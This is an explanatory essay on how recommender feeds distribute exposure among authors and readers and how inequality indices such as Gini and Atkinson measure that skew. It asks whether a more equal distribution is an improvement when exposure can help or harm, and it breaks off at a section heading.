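# Is a more equal distribution of exposure an improvement when exposure can help or harm?

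## What a recommender distributes and how skew is measured

A recommender system is software that picks items from a large stock and shows them to a person in some order. Shops use recommenders for products, and streaming services use them for songs and films. On social media, the items are posts and the ordered list is the feed. A reader reads only a small part of what other people post, so the recommender's choices for readers also determine how large an audience each author has.

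Those audiences vary so much in size that a few authors get most of the views and most authors get hardly any. Around 2020, researchers at LinkedIn and then at Twitter (renamed X in 2023) began using economists' measures of income inequality to track this concentration, or skew. They proposed that engineers consult the measures when deciding which version of a product to release. Applying these measures to views assumes that a view, like a dollar, is good for whoever gets it. That is often true, but a post that reaches people beyond its usual readers can bring its author customers or abuse, and it can help or harm the people who read it. In such cases, a more equal distribution may or may not be an improvement, depending partly on which distribution someone measures and what formula they use.

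### How a feed allocates exposure

Exposure is the number of times an author's posts appeared before readers, or a kind of content appeared before one reader. The usual unit is the impression, one logged occasion when a post was visible to a reader. Engagements are actions a reader takes on a post, such as likes, replies, shares and quotes.

X makes a convenient example of how a feed works because it publishes the code of its main feed, "For You". PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported a release in January 2026, and X (2026) updated the code in May. The software first gathers candidate posts from two pools. In-network posts come from accounts the reader follows. Out-of-network posts come from the rest of the platform, and a retrieval model searches for them. A second model, adapted from xAI's language model Grok, then estimates how likely this reader is to like each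 candidate, reply to it, share it and so on. X's documentation, which HackerNoon reproduced, describes the final score as a weighted combination of those predictions. In symbols, with one weight $w_a$ for each action $a$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \cdot P(\text{reader takes action } a)$$

The highest-scoring posts fill the feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code, scoring narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 50, and 35 of those reach the reader.

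Some of the predicted actions can be complaints. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* pointed out that the formula Twitter released earlier gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet". A ranking score can therefore contain a rough signal of how a view affects the reader, but the score that X describes has no comparable term for how the view affects the author.

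A recommender affects exposure by how it orders items as well as by which items it selects. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* reports experiments in which people voted for stories that the experimenters listed in different orders. A random order spread attention evenly, so the inequality in votes came only from differences in the stories' appeal. A fixed order produced far more inequality, because everyone's attention went to the same few stories at the top. Ordering by popularity had much the same effect, because the list almost stopped changing after 50 people had voted. Some of the skew in a feed therefore comes from the ranking rather than from differences in what people post.

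Researchers measure amplification, the extra reach that ranking adds, by comparison with a feed that has no such ranking, usually a chronological feed that puts the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022) drew on a long-running randomized experiment in which nearly two million daily active accounts kept a chronological feed. Amplification differs from skew, because a system that amplified only little-known authors would make the distribution of views more equal.

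### Author side and audience side

A platform's log of impressions can be used to measure two distributions. The author-side distribution is how many views each author received, and the audience-side distribution is how much content of some kind each reader saw. People discussing "exposure inequality" often switch between the two, even though they can change independently.

Suppose five readers each view 20 posts, giving five authors 0, 0, 0, 10 and 90 views. The author with 10 views writes about extreme dieting. Each reader might account for two of those ten views, or one reader might account for all of them. The distribution of views across authors is the same in both cases, but exposure to dieting content is equal across readers in the first and falls entirely on one reader in the second.

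Research on feeds contains both kinds of count, and some studies mix them. On the audience side, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues used automated accounts to compare Twitter's ranked and chronological timelines during the 2022 US midterm elections, and found that ranking measurably changed readers' exposure to election content. *Auditing Algorithmic Bias on Twitter* also used automated stand-ins for readers, and found that ranking made their exposure to posts by different friends more unequal. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a study of X during the 2024 US presidential election, computed an inequality index over the accounts that appeared in a single monitoring account's timeline. Such an index describes how one reader's attention is divided among authors, but doesn't measure how views are divided among authors across the platform. If every reader saw the same fifty authors equally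 often, inequality within each timeline would be zero, while millions of other authors would have no readers.

### The Lorenz curve and three indices

The Lorenz curve underlies most measures of inequality. It ranks people from fewest views to most and plots the share of all views held by the bottom 10%, the bottom 20%, and so on up to everyone. Perfect equality gives a straight diagonal, since the bottom 20% hold 20% of the views and the bottom 40% hold 40%. Skew makes the curve sag below the diagonal. For the five authors above, the curve stays at zero through the first three, reaches 10% of views at the fourth, and rises to 100% at the fifth.

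The Gini index measures the sag. It equals twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. It also equals the average difference between pairs of people, divided by twice the average amount that people have. For $n$ people with amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{i} x_i}$$

*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives an equivalent version that is easier to work by hand. With the amounts in ascending order,

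$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (2j - n - 1)\,x_j}{n\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j}$$

With five authors, the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Views of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 90 give a numerator of 2 × 10 + 4 × 90 = 380 and a denominator of 5 × 100 = 500, so the Gini index is 0.76. If each author had 20 views, the terms would cancel, giving an index of 0. The maximum for five authors is 0.8, when one author gets all the views, and for millions of authors it is almost 1. For rough comparison, Zhu and Lerman's *Attention Inequality in Social Media* (2016) puts the index below 0.5 for income in the United States and around 0.8 for wealth.

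The top 1% share needs less explaining. It is the total held by the 1% of people who have most, divided by the total held by everyone:

$$S_{1\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } 1\%} x_i}{\sum_{i} x_i}$$

Five authors are too few to have a top 1%, but the same idea applied to the top one of the five gives 90%.

The economist Anthony Atkinson introduced his index in 1970, to deal with a complaint that the Gini index gave too little weight to people at the bottom. It has an adjustable parameter, ε, for how much the person doing the measuring dislikes inequality:

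$$A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

Here μ is the ordinary average, and when ε is 1 the geometric mean replaces the bracketed term. For the five authors with ε at 0.5, the bracketed term is 6.4 views against an average of 20, so the index is 1 − 6.4/20 = 0.68. Someone with that degree of aversion to inequality would consider 6.4 views each, or 32 in total, as good as the actual distribution of 100 views. The index depends heavily on ε, and for the same five authors it rises from about 0.27 at ε = 0.2 to 0.98 at ε = 0.8. When ε is 1 or more, a single author with no views pushes the index to its maximum of 1 whatever the others have, which makes high settings useless on a platform where many authors get no views.

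*Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes how LinkedIn elicited ε from decision-makers. The company asked them to imagine a site on course for a million sessions a week, with half of its members accounting for 95% of the sessions. Engineers could bring the split to 70/30, but only by accepting fewer sessions, and LinkedIn asked for the lowest total the decision-makers would accept. An answer of about 750,000 implies an ε of 0.5. This method takes the decision-maker's utility to be the total multiplied by (1 − A), which assumes that exposure is good, since utility rises with the total for a given A. If the formula were applied to abusive replies instead of sessions, it would count more abuse as a gain.

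### What moves an index and what leaves it alone

LinkedIn chose the Atkinson index for its mathematical properties, several of which the Gini index shares. One is the principle of transfers, which says that moving a unit from someone with more to someone with less lowers measured inequality, as long as the two do not change places in the ranking. If ten views move from the author with 90 to an author with none, the Gini index falls from 0.76 to 0.68. Saint-Jacques and colleagues mention redistributing attention on the feed as a case where the property is useful. The principle holds whatever the units are, so moving ten threats from the most threatened author to one who had received none would lower the index by exactly as much as moving ten compliments in the same way.

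The top 1% share only partly satisfies the principle, because moving views from a moderately popular author to an unknown one doesn't change the share if both are outside the top 1%.

A second property is scale invariance, which means that multiplying everyone's amount by the same number does not change the index. Analysts can therefore compare daily figures with monthly ones, but the index contains no information about the total. If every author's views double, or every reader's exposure to some harmful kind of post doubles, the index stays the same. Adding the same amount to everyone, however, lowers it. If each of the five authors gets 20 extra views, the Gini index drops by half, to 0.38, although no author loses views and the gaps between authors stay the same.

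| Views of the five authors | Total | Gini | Atkinson (ε = 0.5) | Share of top author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 90 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 90% |
| 0, 0, 10, 10, 80 (ten views transferred) | 100 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 0, 0, 0, 20, 180 (everything doubled) | 200 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 90% |
| 20, 20, 20, 30, 110 (20 views added to each) | 200 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 55% |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
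| 0, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 15, 15, 15, 15, 40 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 40% |

The last two rows have the same Gini index, but their Lorenz curves cross. In one, four authors have equally large audiences and the fifth has none. In the other, every author has an audience, but one is well ahead. The first is more unequal by the Atkinson index, and the second is more unequal by the top author's share. Both measures are valid, but they capture different kinds of inequality, so an engineer who picks an index takes a position on whether exclusion at the bottom or dominance at the top is the bigger problem.

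The indices also do not depend on who holds which amount, a property economists call anonymity. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with six people in two demographic groups. When two people from different groups swap amounts, the Gini index stays at 0.25, but the gap between the groups' averages disappears. When people pass resources only to others in their own group, the index falls to 0.21 and the gap does not change.

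### The Twitter study

In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) at Twitter applied these measures to a large social media feed. They wanted to detect unequal outcomes without knowing users' race or gender, which a company often does not record and can infer only with error. They argued that engagement can be treated like income because it is never negative, readers' limited attention keeps it scarce, and it can reflect the material benefit an author gets from the platform. Exposure helps people organize social movements, show their work to employers and build audiences. On marketplaces and streaming services, it can directly produce revenue.

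The data covered over 100 million authors who posted in August 2021 and had at least one follower. It included authors whose posts nobody interacted with, as long as Twitter had selected at least one post for display on a timeline. Twitter logged an impression when at least half of a post was visible for at least half a second. The team also counted profile clicks, likes, Retweets (passing a post on to one's followers), replies and quote Tweets (passing it on with a comment).

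Every kind of engagement, impressions included, was extremely skewed, with a Gini index above 0.95 and a top 1% share above 70%. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Lazovich (2022) reported that the top 1% of authors received almost 80% of impressions and almost 90% of quote Tweets. Lazovich added that skew roughly increases with the effort an engagement requires from the reader. The profile click is an exception, since it was the least skewed kind but takes more effort than viewing a Tweet.

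Differences in how much people post must explain part of this concentration, but probably not most of it. Among the users sampled for *Attention Inequality in Social Media*, the Gini index for the number of tweets was 0.59, yet the top 1% had far more followers than everyone else combined.

Lazovich and colleagues then separated impressions by how the post reached the reader. In-network posts were the least skewed, with about 77% of impressions going to the top 1% of authors. For some out-of-network routes the figure was close to 99%. Their explanation is that an author's in-network audience should grow roughly in line with the number of followers, while out-of-network reach should grow faster, because each new follower who likes a post can also spread it to their own followers.

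A breakdown by follower count fits this account. Among authors with few followers, out-of-network impressions were much more concentrated than in-network ones, so only a small fraction of these authors benefited from reaching strangers. The two kinds of impressions were almost equally concentrated among authors with very many followers.

It is unclear how much of this the algorithms cause. The team acknowledged that it had not separated the recommender's effect from the network's, and left that for later work. It also counted an author who received no impressions through a given route as a zero for that route, so a route that carries few posts will look very skewed even if it favours no one.

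In the 2024 follow-up, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether lower skew goes with smaller gaps between demographic groups. They used 269 million tweets from about 175,000 authors whom other researchers had matched to US voter records, and compared daily inequality in likes and retweets with daily gaps by gender, race and age. The two tended to rise and fall together, with rank correlations of up to 0.61 for single attributes and up to 0.78 for pairs such as age combined with gender. The relationship was not significant for political affiliation alone. This correlation over one year does not show that lowering the skew would narrow the gaps. The researchers counted engagements partly because impressions were not public, and partly because a platform could reduce inequality in impressions simply by showing more low-quality posts from underrepresented groups, whereas an engagement requires a reader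 to respond.

### When less skew may not be an improvement

Lazovich and colleagues say in their limitations that the metrics are most useful where improvement can mean a reduction in skew, and might be less useful for a quantity "where benefit vs. harm is more ambiguous". They do not pursue the point, though it applies to their own data. Twitter's count of quote Tweets includes both those that recommend a post to new readers and those that ridicule it. The formulas also take only amounts of zero or more, so they have no natural way to represent a view that counts as a loss.

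The caveat covers at least four situations, which cause trouble for different reasons. In some, nobody knows whether exposure leaves a person better or worse off. Consider posts that recommend a new, untested sleep supplement. If a platform spreads those posts more evenly among its readers, it can calculate the change in the Gini index but doesn't know the effect on readers' health. A clinical trial could show whether the supplement helps or harms, and one could then judge whether the fall in skew was an improvement.

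A trial that reports only an average effect would not be enough where exposure helps some people and harms others. A guide to counting calories may help a reader whose doctor has advised weight loss and set back a reader who is recovering from an eating disorder. If each sees the guide ten times, exposure is perfectly equal, but one reader benefits and the other is harmed. Showing it twenty times to the first reader and never to the second would probably be better for both, yet it would raise the Gini index from 0 to 0.5, the highest value possible for two people. The difficulty comes from the index's anonymity, which means that swapping the two readers' view counts would leave it unchanged even though the benefit and harm depend on who gets the views.

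Whether exposure helps or harms can also depend on the amount. A reader learns which roads have closed from the first few posts about a nearby wildfire, but the eightieth post that evening may add only dread. Moving some of that reader's excess posts to people who have seen none is a clear gain if everyone ends up informed and nobody is overwhelmed. But with enough posts in circulation, an equal division could leave every reader past the point where more posts do harm. A scale-invariant index can't distinguish these outcomes because it leaves out the absolute number of posts each person receives.

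In the remaining case, the author and the reader have opposite interests in the same view. A post promoting a fraudulent investment makes money for its author at the expense of the people who believe it. When a nurse posts about unsafe conditions at a hospital, readers learn something they need to know, but the nurse may face threats or dismissal. If the fraudster and the nurse both start with small audiences and a change to the recommender gives each of them some of a celebrity's views, the author-side Gini index falls, even though more readers may lose money to the fraudster and the nurse is at greater risk of retaliation.

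## The view that spreading exposure more evenly is an improvement by default

An engineer who sees the Gini index of views fall after a ranking change could treat this as good news until somebody gives a reason not to. This default view does not require every author to have the same audience, and its supporters can accept that flattening (changing a recommender so that exposure is less skewed) is sometimes a mistake. They claim only that anyone who wants to keep a very unequal distribution must justify it.

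### Why unequal shares need a reason

Readers have limited time, so one author's views come mostly at the expense of another's, and those views matter outside the platform. Singh and Joachims (2018) observe in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* that a position in a ranking affects whether an employer interviews an applicant and whether an Airbnb host finds guests. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) warn in *Equity of Attention* that a ride-hailing service that keeps favouring the same drivers could deprive the others of income. Ghosh and colleagues note that a large social media following lets people spread their opinions and charge companies for advertising.

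A little-known author also seems to need the next view more than a famous one does. Do and Usunier (2023), in *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems*, build algorithms on this idea and argue that one more view is worth more to a producer with ten views than to one with 10 million. If the value of an audience grows with the square root of its size, as the Atkinson index with ε at 0.5 implies, the eleventh view is worth about a thousand times as much as a view added to 10 million. If the value grows with the logarithm, the ratio is nearly a million. Under either assumption, moving views from the famous author to the unknown one raises the total value without changing the number of views.

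That reasoning can fail for people who have very little exposure. Someone who needs 100,000 views a month to live off advertising gains little by going from ten views to fifty, and if a platform spreads its views thinly over many such people, none of them might earn a living.

Do and Usunier's algorithm gives a bonus to items that got little exposure in earlier sessions and then sorts by the adjusted score. In their simulations with music data, this reduced inequality between producers with little loss in recommendation quality. Another method, which put strict constraints on each producer's exposure, made the recommendations much worse. The default view is easier to defend if a method like the first can even out exposure with so little loss to listeners.

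The argument also depends on the platform's role in distributing attention. Rankings traditionally follow the Probability Ranking Principle, which puts the items a user is most likely to find relevant first. Singh and Joachims point out that the principle is four decades old and was developed for finding books in a library, where the rights of the items being ranked are of little concern. They ask whether it still suits a ranking of people.

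Singh and Joachims give an example with six applicants for a software job. The men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.80 means that 80% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts every man above every woman. Attention falls off quickly down a list, and under the usual formula, in which position $j$ gets exposure in proportion to $1/\log(1+j)$, the women get about 45% less exposure than the men. (Singh and Joachims put the shortfall at 30%, which is close to the gap measured as a share of the top position's exposure.) An average difference of 0.03 in relevance cannot justify a gap that large. The gap comes from showing everyone the same sorted list.

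The comparison with money is limited because every view takes up some of a reader's time. When a platform moves a view from one author to another, it also changes what somebody reads. Singh and Joachims accept that fairness to the people being ranked trades off against the ranking's usefulness to the people searching, and they expect the right balance to depend on the application.

### How much of an audience is luck

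If large audiences simply reflected better work, famous people could cite the quality of their work as the reason they get more exposure. The classic evidence against this explanation is the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of bands and songs, while the others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds" with separate download counts, all starting from zero, so the experiment in effect ran eight times from the same starting point.

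Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. In a second experiment, the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, and inequality rose further. The most downloaded songs also varied between worlds, and varied more in the second experiment. Songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

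The second experiment made the counts more noticeable and moved popular songs to the top, so it can't separate the effect of copying other people from the effect of position. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that did. It showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts and asked them to pick one to three of ten posts they would like to read more about. Different participants saw the same ten posts in rotated order, with or without the numbers of upvotes and comments.

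Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of selection by about 40%. A post with a one-in-four chance at the top would drop to about one in six. Only 27 participants said position had influenced them, while 550 mentioned the content. Participants rated a post's quality about the same wherever it appeared, so lower posts were selected less often without seeming worse. Showing the upvotes and comments made no detectable difference, perhaps because every post on a feed of popular posts has many of both. Picking from a screenshot is an artificial task, but the result suggests that authors can lose a substantial part of their audience because of placement alone.

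Early luck can then build on itself. Ionescu, Hannák and Pagan (2023), in *The role of luck in the success of social media influencers*, studied this with a mathematical model in which all readers agree on which creators are better. At each step, the recommender shows every reader one creator, and the reader follows that creator if they are better than everyone the reader already follows. The chance of appearing depends on the creator's current number of followers, $f_i$:

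$$P(\text{creator } i \text{ appears}) = \frac{(1+f_i)^{\alpha}}{\sum_j (1+f_j)^{\alpha}}$$

When α is 0, all creators have the same chance of appearing. When α is 1, a creator with 99 followers is ten times as likely to appear as one with 9. Negative values favour creators with few followers, and when α is infinite, only the most-followed creator appears.

In that last case, the first round decides the outcome. Nobody has followers yet, so the first recommendations are random, and afterwards readers see only the creator who gained the most followers in that round. With ten creators and many readers, the best creator has about a one-in-ten chance of finishing first. With any finite α, every reader eventually finds the best creator, but this can take a long time, and creators in the middle can still finish in the wrong order. In simulations, creators generally had a better chance of a following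 that matched their quality when the recommender favoured less popular creators. Readers did better when it favoured popular ones, so Ionescu and colleagues doubt that platforms have an incentive to change.

The same model shows that luck cannot explain all the skew in followings. If the recommender gives every creator equal exposure, a reader follows the fifth-best creator only if that person turns up before all four better ones, which happens one time in five. On average, the fifth-best creator ends up with a fifth as many followers as the best, the tenth-best with a tenth, and so on. Even with equal exposure, the top ten of 1,000 creators would have about 39% of all follows.

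Recent work on language models points to a similar mixture. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had three models repeatedly recommend 10 posts out of 100, drawing on 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter users. When the models were given only the text, the authors they recommended had about 57,000 followers on average, compared with 6,300 for those they passed over. When they were also given each post's likes and retweets, the average rose to about 116,000. A few huge accounts can dominate such averages. Still, the models had no popularity data in the text-only test, so they must have selected for something in the writing of popular authors. The further rise came from the likes and retweets, which showed who had already attracted attention.

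Luck therefore affects which good authors become famous more than it affects whether good authors do better than bad ones. This weakens any individual author's claim to an enormous audience, but it does not show that audiences should be equal.

### Exposure in proportion to merit

The main rival standard says that people should get exposure in proportion to their merit. Biega and colleagues call their version equity of attention. If $a_i$ is the attention that person $i$ receives and $r_i$ is how relevant that person is to the search, they require, for any two people,

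$$\frac{a_1}{r_1} = \frac{a_2}{r_2}$$

Biega and colleagues use the rule that someone twice as relevant should get twice the attention. No single list can achieve this, because attention depends on position and two equally relevant people can't both be first. They therefore apply the rule to each person's total attention and relevance over many rankings. Their software reorders each new list to reduce the accumulated mismatch between the two, while keeping the list's quality above a set minimum. People with nearly equal relevance scores take turns at the top.

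Later work kept the principle. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) requires exposure in proportion to merit, which each application defines for itself. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents proportional attention as a form of equal opportunity. Proportional exposure is stricter than the everyday idea that better work should rank higher, which a sorted list satisfies however small the differences in merit are. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) argues that items of comparable relevance should also get comparable exposure, which prevents the runaway popularity that the everyday idea allows.

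Proportional exposure and equal exposure often require the same change. Among the six job applicants, the proportional rule would give the women about 4% less exposure than the men instead of 45% less. Using almost the same scores, Singh and Joachims found that giving the two groups equal exposure lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than half a percent.

The two standards give different results when relevance differs a lot. Singh and Joachims also consider women with scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 against men with scores of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80. Equal exposure for the groups would then fill roughly every second place with someone hardly any employer wants. Under the proportional rule, some skew is usually right. Three authors with relevance of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 should get 40, 40 and 20 of every 100 views, which gives a Gini index of 0.13. So moving from 0.5 to 0.13 would be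 an improvement, but going all the way to 0 would be a mistake.

The skew in exposure on a real platform might already be proportional to merit. Lazovich found that the top 1% of authors on Twitter received almost 80% of impressions. For that to be proportional, the average author in the top 1% would have to be nearly 400 times as relevant as the average author in the other 99%. This is somewhat plausible because relevance adds up over readers and posts. A news agency that posts all day in English is relevant to far more people than someone who shares family photographs with thirty friends. But a ratio that large needs evidence, and the amount of engagement the top authors receive is not enough on its own.

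Past exposure can itself make authors popular, which weakens the objection that popular authors have earned their popularity. Biega and colleagues use the system's prediction of relevance as a proxy for worth. When a system learns its predictions from clicks and likes, authors who have been near the top will look more relevant than they are. Singh and Joachims mention methods that correct click data for such biases. Those methods could remove some of the effect that Chan and colleagues measured, but not necessarily the effect of people copying one another, as participants did in Music Lab.

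Biega and colleagues concede that equal attention may be the right aim when someone suspects a ranking is biased but can't confidently correct it, or when there is no query to be relevant to, as on a website that lists the candidates in an election. So someone who wants exposure to follow merit but can't measure merit has a reason to start from equality. Popularity is still some evidence of merit, though, because the best songs in Music Lab rarely failed.

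The objection is most convincing for posts by authors a reader follows, because a platform that withholds those posts to even out exposure overrides the reader's choice. The platform itself chooses which out-of-network posts a reader sees, so the default view is stronger for these posts. Their exposure was also more unequal on Twitter.

### Inequality checks at LinkedIn

LinkedIn has applied something close to the default view. It tests new features with A/B tests, which give the new version to one random group of users while another keeps the old one. Analysts normally compare the groups' averages. Saint-Jacques and colleagues also compared inequality within each group, using the Atkinson index for quantities such as sessions and job applications, and checked whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. They interpret a rise of 0.01 in the index to mean that a decision-maker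 with the chosen aversion to inequality would rather lose 1% of sessions than release the feature.

An experiment on only some members can show inequality falling when it has risen across the whole membership. Suppose eight members visit once a week, one visits four times and one visits ten times. A test on the last two raises the four visits to six. Between those two, the Atkinson index (with ε at 0.5) falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Among all ten it rises from 0.21 to 0.23, because the other eight are now further behind. LinkedIn therefore also estimates the effect on its whole membership. Relying on the index alone is still a problem, because it rises here even though nobody has lost anything. Do and Usunier avoid this problem by accepting any change that helps some people and harms no one, and giving priority to the worst off only when interests conflict.

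Each month, a team at LinkedIn identified the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and met with the engineers responsible. If inequality had fallen, the team encouraged them to continue. If it had risen, the team usually recommended looking for the cause, such as a difference between countries or between members with strong and weak professional networks. A presumption in favor of equality should work this way, with a rise in inequality prompting questions but not automatically blocking the release.

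After more than a year and thousands of experiments, Saint-Jacques and colleagues reported that effects on inequality were often unintended. In one case, LinkedIn engineers promoted a feature and saw no harm on average to the rest of the site, but engagement became more unequal, and the company eventually cancelled the promotion. Faster pages, a version of the app for slow connections, and a few notifications in a new member's first week mostly helped the least active members.

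The most detailed case is a feature that told job seekers about suitable vacancies within minutes of posting. It raised applications overall and narrowed the gap between well-connected and poorly connected members. Saint-Jacques and colleagues give two explanations: people with weak networks had been less likely to hear about these jobs from acquaintances, and some people don't apply once they see that many others have. Applications also became more evenly spread across vacancies, as employers who had received very few began to receive more.

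That last finding is the closest LinkedIn comes to measuring authors' exposure. Most of its figures measure how much members used the site, not how many people saw their posts. The size of the benefits is also unknown, because LinkedIn multiplied its published results for the job feature by a random number to keep the true values confidential.

Another experiment shows why the index should be reported with an average. LinkedIn bundled notifications so that a member whose post drew 55 reactions would not get 55 separate alerts. Inequality in engagement fell because the change mainly affected the most active members. Bundling may well have made the site more pleasant for them, but it did not help the least engaged members.

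### Skew as a stand-in for gaps between groups

Supporters of the default view also argue that a less skewed distribution might bring fairer treatment of women, minorities or the young, even when a platform has no demographic data. Ghosh and colleagues found correlations on Twitter between daily inequality in engagement and most demographic gaps, which seem to support this argument.

However, the correlations with skew were highest when the gaps were measured as the typical difference between the groups' average engagement. They were lower for the other measure, which compares only the worst-off group with the best-off. This is a serious limitation because people usually worry most about the worst-off groups.

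The first measure also counts gaps in raw likes and retweets, so the correlation may have a less encouraging explanation. When one person's tweet goes viral, that day's Gini index rises, and so does the average for that person's demographic groups. Skew and the demographic gap would then be correlated even if the recommender treated every group the same. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the ordinary popularity of influencers from unfair treatment, and call for experiments.

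Simulated networks show a similar pattern. In *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022) generated networks of 2,000 people divided into a majority and a minority group. They ranked everyone with PageRank, known from web search, and with an algorithm that suggests accounts to follow. Across the networks, more skewed rankings tended to represent the groups less fairly. Yet skew was high in all of them, including those where the minority had its proper share of top places. Whether the minority got that share depended mainly on its size and on how strongly people preferred to link to their own group. A platform could reduce the advantage of already popular accounts without changing that preference.

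Some gaps in exposure arise because a recommender selects some kinds of content more often than others. In the text-only test by Pagan and colleagues, the models over-represented authors aged 65 and above by 3.5 percentage points. Older authors wrote more about news and social concerns, which the models selected more often. Spreading views over more authors could still leave younger people under-represented if the recommender kept selecting the same topics.

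Skew and group gaps don't have to change together. In the six-person examples from Ghosh and colleagues, either one could change while the other stayed the same. Although a rise in skew is a sensible reason to look for a demographic problem, a fall is poor evidence that a platform has solved one.

### What the default assumes about a view

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that exposure benefits the person who gets it. Do and Usunier state this openly when they write that users want good rankings and "content producers want high exposure". Biega and colleagues likewise say that people in a ranking strongly want to be near the top. Both premises are reasonable for musicians, drivers and job applicants, who make up most of the examples in this literature.

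The argument from diminishing returns depends most on the premise that exposure is a benefit. It supports moving a view from a famous author to one with ten views because the lesser-known author gains more than the famous one loses. If the view brings abuse, the lesser-known author gains nothing and takes on a burden that the famous one may be better equipped to bear. The argument from luck also depends on the premise. On that argument, a windfall should be shared because nobody has a special claim to it, but this gives no similar reason to spread bad luck to people who have escaped it.

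The case for spreading exposure evenly is also hard to apply to audiences. Someone who sees far more chess videos than other people usually has no unfair advantage, and people who see none are not deprived. Showing everyone the same number of chess videos would please hardly anyone.

Treating a more even spread of exposure as an improvement by default is sensible only where exposure usually helps. A supporter could reply that evidence of harm can overturn the default, but the default still applies until someone has that evidence. For vacancies on LinkedIn, it is safe to assume that exposure usually helps, since an employer with two applicants almost certainly wants more. For a general social feed, someone would first have to find out how often a larger audience leaves an author better off.

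## The view that exposure counts only through the good or harm it does

Some people think exposure matters only because it can leave an author better or worse off. Views bring an author customers, friends or threats, so these people judge a distribution of views only by the lives that result from it.

Sen (1979) made a more general version of this point in economics. In *Equality of What?*, he asked egalitarians what they want people to have equal amounts of. The political philosopher John Rawls had proposed an index of "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, which he assumed every rational person wants. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in this, because advantage lies in what goods do for a person, not in the goods themselves. Needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size, so two people with the same income can be in very different positions. The objection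 is stronger for views than for income. Rawls could at least assume that everyone would like more money, but some authors would pay to have fewer people looking at them.

Sen calls the strict form of this position welfarism. A welfarist judges a state of affairs entirely by the utilities in it, where utility means a person's happiness or the satisfaction of their desires. Utilitarians are welfarists who add the utilities up. To judge a feed in this way, they need a value function, $v(x)$, for how much better or worse off an author is with $x$ views than with none. The value of a distribution is then

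$$W = \sum_i v(x_i)$$

### Atkinson's theorem

Diminishing returns can still give a welfarist a strong reason to prefer equal shares. In Sen's version of the argument, people divide a cake, and anyone who wants the largest total welfare should keep moving cake to whoever would gain most from the next bite. If people are alike, they end up with equal slices. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity" because the utilitarian arrives at equality without valuing it.

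Atkinson's *On the Measurement of Inequality* (1970) extended the argument from perfect equality to comparisons between unequal distributions. Aaberge et al. (2017) credit the paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality, and add that Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, give a precise statement of the theorem. It compares two ways of dividing the same total among the same people, on three conditions:

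- The total is fixed.
- Everyone has the same value function, and social value is the sum over people.
- The function is increasing and strictly concave, which means that each additional unit is worth something but less than the one before.

One division is then better for every such function exactly when its Lorenz curve is never below the other's and is above it at some point.

The proof depends on averaging. Foster and colleagues note that when one division has the higher Lorenz curve, it is always possible to produce it from the other by smoothing. Each person's new amount is a weighted average of everybody's old amounts, with weights that keep the total the same. Going from 0, 0, 0, 10 and 90 views to 20 each is the simplest case, because every weight is one fifth. For a concave function, the value of an average is higher than the average of the values:

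$$v(20) > \frac{v(0)+v(0)+v(0)+v(10)+v(90)}{5}$$

Multiplying both sides by five shows that the equal division has the higher total. Partial smoothing works in the same way.

The theorem is about Lorenz curves and does not extend to every fall in the Gini index. Suppose five authors go from 14, 14, 14, 14 and 44 views to 0, 25, 25, 25 and 25. The Gini index falls from 0.24 to 0.20, but the Lorenz curves cross. If the value of an audience is the square root of its size, the total value drops from 21.6 to 20, mostly because one author loses all their views. If each of an author's first 25 views is worth 1 and later views are worth almost nothing, the total rises from about 81 to 100. Both functions have diminishing returns, so knowing that returns diminish is not enough to tell from the index alone whether this change was an improvement.

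### Curvature matters more than sign

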